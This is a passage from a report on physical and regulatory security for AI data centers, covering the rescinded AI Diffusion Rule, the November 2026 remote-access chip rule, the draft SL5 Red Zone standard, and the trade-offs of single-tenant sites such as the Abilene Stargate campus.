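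| 16. Transit | Vetted shippers, a chain of custody, anti-tampering measures, and inspection on arrival | Covers the trip through the loading dock |
| 17. Disposal | Verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of chips | The operator couldn't simply throw out abandoned chips |
| 18. Personnel | Vetting of people with unescorted access, and a program to detect insider threats | Might cover other tenants' engineers |

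Paragraph 15 is the source of Shah and Feldman's statement that the rule kept weights and other companies' data on separate servers. The paragraph doesn't specify a distance between those servers, so a company could have put its own server in a cabinet next to a Chinese tenant's and still met that requirement.

The limits on outgoing data were much stricter. If a connection could carry the weights out within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only answers users' questions. For the one-terabyte example model, that threshold is about half a megabit per second. The 100-megabit limit considered earlier is about 200 times faster.

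Paragraph 18 could have had the largest effect on neighboring tenants. It required companies to exclude people who had worked for China's government, military or intelligence services, and to look more closely at anyone who had worked for a Chinese company. If "data center" meant the whole building, all of a Chinese tenant's engineers would have needed vetting or an escort, but if it meant only the validated company's hall, they could have come and gone as before.

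The 15-minute response time looks generous, since even the break-in-rated cages in Stockholm only had to hold out for ten.

Many of these duties would have fallen on companies that didn't own the chips. BIS acknowledges in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that one company may own the building, another may guard it and a third may own the computers. The owner of the computers had to apply and name the others, and BIS could ask them for written assurances. A cloud provider renting a hall would therefore have needed its landlord's cooperation.

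Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 also applied when a company from the United States or a close ally used a license exception to store the most advanced weights in other countries, even if the site wasn't validated. They didn't apply to an American developer that kept its weights in the United States and didn't seek validated status.

### From unenforced to rescinded

The AI Diffusion Rule is no longer in force. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. Older sources disagree about its status because the government stopped enforcing it long before it repealed it:

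| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The rule took effect, with most compliance due by May 15 |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce said it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it |
| January 15, 2026 | The deadline for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 passed without enforcement |
| February 26, 2026 | BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review |
| March 13, 2026 | BIS withdrew the replacement |
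| May 12, 2026 | Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said the 2025 rule was still legally in effect |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule took effect and rescinded it |

Commerce's wording added to the confusion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that one version of the May 2025 press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while another said it had "initiated" one. GAO also concluded that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule.

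Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS soon withdrew the first replacement, a draft rule. The draft would have let US officials inspect medium-sized foreign clusters in person, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. An official told Reuters that the draft had never gone beyond an early stage.

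Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule removed the control on model weights and the validated end-user program for data centers. The security conditions in Supplement No. 10 therefore no longer have a program to apply to. Shah and Feldman were right in practice when they called the earlier rule "effectively dead" in September, though it was still formally part of the regulations.

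Companies that ignored the old rule probably face little legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned before the repeal that the government has five years to act on export violations, but the new rule says that the old one "has never been enforced".

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centers in third countries. Suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to fill 94 eight-chip servers.

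The rule limits how much computing Chinese companies can rent. Shah and Feldman describe a different problem, which is how close those companies can get to an American company's machines. A Chinese company with a cage full of ordinary servers wouldn't trigger the rule.

American export rules may help an AI company find out about its neighbors. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department expects chip suppliers to obtain information on how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control them directly or indirectly. If the data center refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem. Data centers that want American chips therefore have a strong reason to learn who owns their customers. They could use the same records to answer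 a tenant's question about its neighbors, though the rules don't appear to require them to.

The duty also continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a building can need new authorization if their use changes. Data centers that already provide more than the threshold to a restricted company have 90 days, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

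The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for recipients with an American headquarters or parent, subject to reporting. An American cloud company can therefore install its own chips in a rented hall in Malaysia without a license, regardless of who rents the neighboring hall.

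Parts of the rule could change. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and its authority may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers and used to say that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power.

### Chinese equipment and the NIST draft

Other proposals deal with the equipment in the building. According to Shah and Feldman, the Commerce Department drafted a measure to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for American data centers. The Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earths, metals used in many electronics.

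The idea has since returned. The Yeshiva World's *TRUMP MOVE*, citing Reuters, says the administration is drafting measures that could keep Chinese-made data center equipment out of critical infrastructure and federal buildings, even if final assembly happens outside China. Officials are looking at cooling fans, power meters, chips and fiber-optic equipment that could secretly send out data or allow remote access. A ban could reduce the risk of parts compromised at the factory, but it wouldn't stop someone from altering an approved part later. The final wording would determine whether an ordinary colocation building counts as critical infrastructure.

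Shah and Feldman also want the government to set minimum standards for data centers with sensitive AI projects, covering building access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment, including servers, storage, networks and management systems. It leaves the site, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative".

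Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. Its introduction describes the wider security framework as ongoing work and gives no date for the companion effort. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, so a tenant that wants particular guards, locks or staff checks still has to get them written into its contract.

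## What a single-tenant building changes

A company that has a data center building to itself doesn't share the corridors, loading dock or power equipment with other tenants. It may still share them with a landlord, a builder, several carriers and a cloud provider. How much control the company gains depends mostly on who runs the building.

### Three ways to get a whole building

The quickest way to get a single-tenant building is to lease a finished one from an operator, if a suitable building is empty. The walls, doors and cable routes are already in place, and the operator usually keeps its own engineers there to run the power and cooling.

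A company can also have a developer build to its requirements and then lease the building for many years, an arrangement called build-to-suit. The tenant can ask for thicker walls or a second cable entrance while changes still cost little. The lease specifies who runs the building afterward.

Finally, a company can own its building and run it. It then chooses the guards, engineers and contractors, and no landlord keeps a key.

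A company can control a data center without owning it. Data Center Frontier's *Blue Owl Builds a Capital Platform for the Hyperscale AI Era* (2026) describes deals in which investors put up the money while companies such as Meta and Microsoft keep control of operations. For security purposes, such a building should work much like one the company owns.

### Who is on the premises at Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is OpenAI's flagship site. Its developer, Crusoe (2024), described the first two buildings as build-to-suit and fully leased to one large cloud company. That company is evidently Oracle, which has agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to a press report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Bisnow reports that Crusoe holds the land on a ground lease from another developer, Lancium.

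Six companies therefore have a stake in a site with one tenant. The last column is an estimate:

| Company | Role | Likely presence on site |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Leases out the land and provides power infrastructure | Power engineers and their contractors |
| Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Finance the buildings with Crusoe | Occasional inspections |
| Crusoe | Designs, builds and operates the buildings | Builders, building engineers and their contractors |
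| Oracle | Leases the buildings and buys the chips | Server technicians and their suppliers |
| OpenAI | Rents the computing power | Perhaps only visits |

Crusoe said in 2024 that it would operate the data center, while Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) says that Oracle operates the facilities as part of its cloud. Crusoe probably looks after the buildings and Oracle looks after the computers, which is how a colocation operator and its tenant divide the work. Two contracts would then separate OpenAI from the company whose engineers run the cooling.

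O'Brien (2026) reports in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* that Crusoe is also putting up two buildings for Microsoft next to the ones for Oracle and OpenAI. Microsoft's staff should have no reason to enter Oracle's buildings, and Microsoft will have its own power plant, but some of Crusoe's contractors may work on both sites.

The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) recommends that security staff assess a site's current and future neighbors before their company buys land or signs a lease. Future neighbors are hard to predict. OpenAI had itself considered taking the extra space at Abilene, and Microsoft announced its plans only after OpenAI's first buildings were running. A tenant concerned about future neighbors could ask for a say in who moves in next door.

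### What goes and what stays

The table compares typical arrangements with an ordinary shared building. A lease can move any of these duties from one company to the other.

| Shared part | Leased from an operator | Built to order and leased | Owned and run by its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Other tenants' cages and engineers go; the landlord keeps keys | The same, but the tenant chooses the walls and doors | The user holds all the keys |
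| Lobby and corridors | Other tenants go; the landlord's guards often stay | The tenant specifies doors and cameras; the lease decides who guards them | The user picks the guards |
| Loading dock | Other tenants' deliveries go; the landlord's staff may still sign for boxes | The tenant can ask for a secure receiving room | The user's staff sign; outside drivers still arrive |
| Meet-me room | Other tenants' panels go; carriers stay | The tenant can ask for a second room and cable entrance | Carriers stay, but the user decides who escorts them |
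| Power and cooling | No neighbor uses the equipment; the landlord runs it | The tenant decides how much spare equipment to have; the landlord often runs it | The user runs it, with help from the makers' technicians |
| Staff | The landlord's engineers and contractors stay | The developer's engineers often stay | The user's own employees and contractors |

The biggest improvement is in the hall and corridors. Guards in a shared building expect to see engineers from companies they have never heard of, but in a single-tenant building, anyone who doesn't work for the tenant, the landlord or one of their suppliers is out of place. Guards can keep a much shorter list of people to admit, and a foreign company can't get its staff into the building by renting a cabinet.

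Having a single tenant improves security less at the loading dock. Another company's engineer can't pick up the wrong crate, but a thief posing as a carrier could still try to collect a shipment. The meet-me room no longer contains other tenants' equipment, though the tenant's traffic still leaves over cables that carriers own and maintain.

A sole tenant shares no wiring with neighbors, which removes the side channels that Islam and Ren studied and the risk that another tenant will overload oversold equipment. The equipment can still fail. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) reports that winter weather disrupted liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days. Oracle called that week's news coverage of the site "false and incorrect", but its quoted statement doesn't mention the outage.

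The plant also still needs outside technicians. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the Abilene campus, GE Vernova and Solar Turbines are each supplying half the turbines for its backup power station. Both manufacturers may send people to service the turbines, or may monitor them remotely.

A single-tenant building reveals more about its tenant than a shared one does. Its utility meter shows one company's power use instead of the combined use of many tenants. Outsiders can also learn a lot from permits and photographs. Lockwood's notes list the floor area, estimated cost and planned completion dates of one Abilene building. A company with a suite among hundreds of other tenants is much harder to find.

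Even if the user owns everything, dishonest employees and customers who share the machines remain dangers. A dishonest employee may have more access than any landlord's technician. If the building's only occupant is a cloud provider, thousands of outside companies may run software inside it without visiting. NIST's draft lists both dangers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

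This second danger may be small at Abilene. Oladimeji (2025) reports in *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus is Officially Live* that Oracle's cloud is using the first two buildings for OpenAI, and no source mentions other customers there. An extra wall can't separate customers who share machines, though confidential computing can help.

### What the draft SL5 standard would require

Common security standards don't cover how to protect an AI cluster in a single-tenant building. The Foundation for American Innovation concluded that developers and operators must either treat such a site like a traditional data center or improvise their own controls.

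The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, is much stricter. It is meant to protect against a government operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. This first version mainly covers requirements that companies have to plan for years ahead, such as construction.

The draft calls the areas that may hold protected models or secrets Red Zones. It bases them on the US government's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive intelligence, known as SCIFs. The table compares a Red Zone with an ordinary mesh cage:

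| | Red Zone in the draft | Ordinary mesh cage |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling; no windows unless safety codes require them | Mesh walls, often open above or under the floor |
| Radio | Shielding around the zone, shielded cabinets for machines that hold the most sensitive models, and no wireless devices | Most signals escape |
| Entrances | A mantrap at every one | A gate, with a mantrap at the front of the building |
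| People | Two people with the highest level of vetting present at all times; everyone else has an escort and a log of what they do | Anyone the tenant approves, often alone |
| Cables leaving the area | Hardened or alarmed conduit for traffic from the machines that hold the weights, even if it is encrypted | Open trays through shared space |

The shielded cabinets have to weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power. Half-inch cage mesh weakens Wi-Fi by only about 14 decibels. The draft leaves open whether the cabinets need the full 100.

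The two-person requirement could be expensive. If it means that two people must be in the zone around the clock, that is 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. If it means only that nobody may be there alone, a zone that people rarely enter would need fewer employees. In either case, a repair engineer without the highest vetting needs one of these employees as an escort for the whole visit.

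Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked in approved containers when nobody is there, and within 5 minutes if it is in open storage. A hall of running servers presumably counts as open storage, so the guards would have 5 minutes.

The draft doesn't require a single-tenant building. It allows Black Zones, which are areas with no network path to the protected information, in the same facility as a Red Zone. The definition depends only on network access, so another company could arguably occupy a Black Zone. People who run colocation sites also helped develop the standard.

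A later version could be stricter. The draft lists as an open question whether the machines that hold the weights need their own cabinet, room or building. It also leaves open how to isolate the power, cooling and fire protection that several Red Zones share. MATS, a research program that places people with the SL5 team, says the team is working on an AI version of the secure-room rules and the next version of the standard.

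Even on a campus of its own, a developer would have to protect some cables. The draft requires protected conduit for traffic between buildings when it connects machines that hold the weights. A developer that spread one training run across Abilene's eight buildings would need to protect the cables between them, much like those in the riser between two rented halls. The draft also keeps each group of these machines in a single facility, so if each building counted as a separate facility, machines in different buildings couldn't connect directly at all.

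Probably no commercial site meets the draft today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practices at leading AI developers don't reach Security Level 5.

### Whether a rented suite could meet it

Secure rooms can be in leased space. Mondaq's *Leasing SCIF Space* advises landlords whose buildings already contain such rooms for government agencies and contractors. Under the government's rules, in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), controlled entrances and elevators in the surrounding building count as an extra layer of security if a formal agreement covers them or the room's owner manages them.

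The walls could be manageable too. Under the rules, a secure room can reuse an existing wall of brick, concrete or something similarly strong. One suggested design for new walls has plasterboard over steel mesh with three-quarter-inch openings, much like cage mesh. The floor and ceiling have to be as strong as the walls, and the tenant has to protect every place where a pipe, duct or cable goes through, including the large pipes in a suite with liquid cooling.

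The operator's cooperation would be harder to get. It would have to agree to:

- **Stay out.** Its technicians could enter only with one of the tenant's vetted staff. Emergency entry would need its own rules.
- **Allow heavy construction.** Shielding, mantraps and separate power conditioning could disrupt other tenants while the work is going on.
- **Give up some cable space.** The tenant would need its own protected conduit through the shared trays and risers to any other secure site. It wouldn't need ordinary cross-connects, because the draft bans connections to outside networks.
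- **Identify the neighbors.** The government rules call it "critical" to identify the other occupants of the building and those next to it, which conflicts with operators' usual secrecy about their customers.

Mondaq's article warns that altering an existing secure room to meet the government's newer rules may cost more than a complete rebuild. The same is probably true of converting an ordinary suite, so a tenant would do better with a hall in an unfinished building.

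A rented suite could therefore probably meet the March draft's physical requirements if the operator treated it almost as a separate building, but a mesh cage couldn't. A company that needs this much separation may find it simpler to have its own building, especially since the rules on shared plant could still change.

The ban on outside connections also means a company couldn't use the suite to run a public chatbot. RAND's proposed inference centers have a similar limitation, though RAND says companies could build them now with proven technologies.

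### Money, time and distance

A single-tenant building makes sense only for a large cluster. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) describes a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first 206 megawatts at Abilene, or about $16.5 million per megawatt. The firm also worked on a $2.3 billion construction loan for the project. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas* puts the joint venture for the full 1.2 gigawatts at $15 billion, or $12.5 million per megawatt. These figures probably don't include the chips, which Oracle buys.

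At $16.5 million per megawatt, a building for the 14 GB200 cabinets in the earlier example, which draw 1.7 megawatts, would cost about $28 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because one small tenant would have to pay for all the guards, fences and backup generators.

A new building also takes time. Crusoe broke ground at Abilene in June 2024, and the first two buildings were live by the end of September 2025, about 15 months later, which is fast for a site of this size. In 2024, Crusoe expected the tenant to start moving in during the first half of 2025. A finished suite could be ready as soon as the tenant's equipment arrives, if its building has enough power.

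Delays matter more in AI than in most industries because the chips go out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that power for the planned Abilene expansion was about a year away, by which time Nvidia's next generation of chips would be available. This may have been one reason OpenAI dropped the expansion. If a security feature adds months to construction, the computing a developer loses could be worth far more than the building materials.

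Distance from carriers is a smaller problem. Abilene is roughly 290 kilometers from Dallas, the nearest large hub for network carriers. Light travels that far through fiber in about 1.5 milliseconds, a delay a chatbot user wouldn't notice. But a remote site may have only a few fiber routes, and excavators are more likely to cut a long route than a short one. The site also has to pay for long-distance fiber, while a tenant in a Dallas carrier hotel can reach dozens of networks with a cable across the building.

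### How little of the budget goes to security

Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, a paper for the Security Industry Association, estimates that physical security takes up 5 percent or less of a data center's construction budget, and sometimes less than 1 percent when major companies build at scale. On a $3.4 billion project like Abilene's first phase, 5 percent would be $170 million and 1 percent would be $34 million. Crusoe's actual spending on security there is not public.

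The paper draws on manufacturers, installers and operators but cites no survey for these percentages, and many of the association's members sell security equipment. A low percentage also doesn't prove that security is poor, because power and cooling for AI cost so much that everything else makes up a smaller share.

Still, the figure suggests that better security needn't make a building unaffordable, since doubling a 1 percent security budget would add only 1 percent to the cost of construction. Dunton says that companies often cut security late in a project to save money, then have to pay for redesigns. SL5 would cost much more than ordinary fences and cameras, but Thiergart and colleagues don't give a price.

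### Many builders and few locks

Construction brings in large numbers of people before the tenant can lock the doors. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reports that around 700 union tradespeople will work on another campus for OpenAI and Oracle. Builders can reach the inside of the walls, the ducts and the cable routes, which few people see after the building is finished.

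The best-known example of this risk is the US embassy in Moscow, where American officials discovered in the 1980s that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of a new building. Some of the concrete sections came from sites where no American was watching. The United States stopped work in 1985 and later had vetted American workers replace the top floors, and the building didn't open until 2000. Data center builders don't normally work for a hostile government, but a government that wanted a model's weights could recruit one.

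The US government's rules for secure rooms now treat construction as part of security and require a construction security plan before the government awards the building contract. The rules give preference to American companies with American workers, and suggest identity checks and random searches at the site's entrances. SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a presentation from a society of military engineers, says the plan should also cover neighboring spaces and the shipping and storage of materials. It recommends giving contractors detailed drawings to build from, not just the name of the government standard.

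Commercial projects are often less careful. According to Dunton, many contractors are new to data centers and bring assumptions from shops or warehouses. Subcontractors may substitute parts without anyone noticing until something fails. Some operators have discovered missing or badly installed security equipment only after the warranty ran out.

Using several security installers makes this harder to control. Dunton says many operators use five or more because one company can't keep up with the speed and spread of construction. The Security Industry Association's 2026 principles favor fewer vendors and fewer systems. An operator that needs several installers could give each one only the plans for its part of the site.

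Large sites also operate for months or years while parts of them are still being built. In March 2026, two of the buildings at Abilene were running AI workloads while Crusoe was still working on the other six. Dunton warns that this puts live servers and guards next to heavy construction, and recommends separate access zones and temporary cameras. When someone renovates a secure room, the government rules require barriers between builders and working areas. Separate buildings like Abilene's should be easier to fence off than a finished hall beside an unfinished one.

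Fitting out a rented suite takes far fewer builders than constructing a whole building, but they work in a building that other companies are using. A company that leases a finished building avoids a construction site, but it takes on whatever its builders left inside and may never learn who they were. A tenant that has a building built to order can send its own inspector to look inside the walls before the builders close them.
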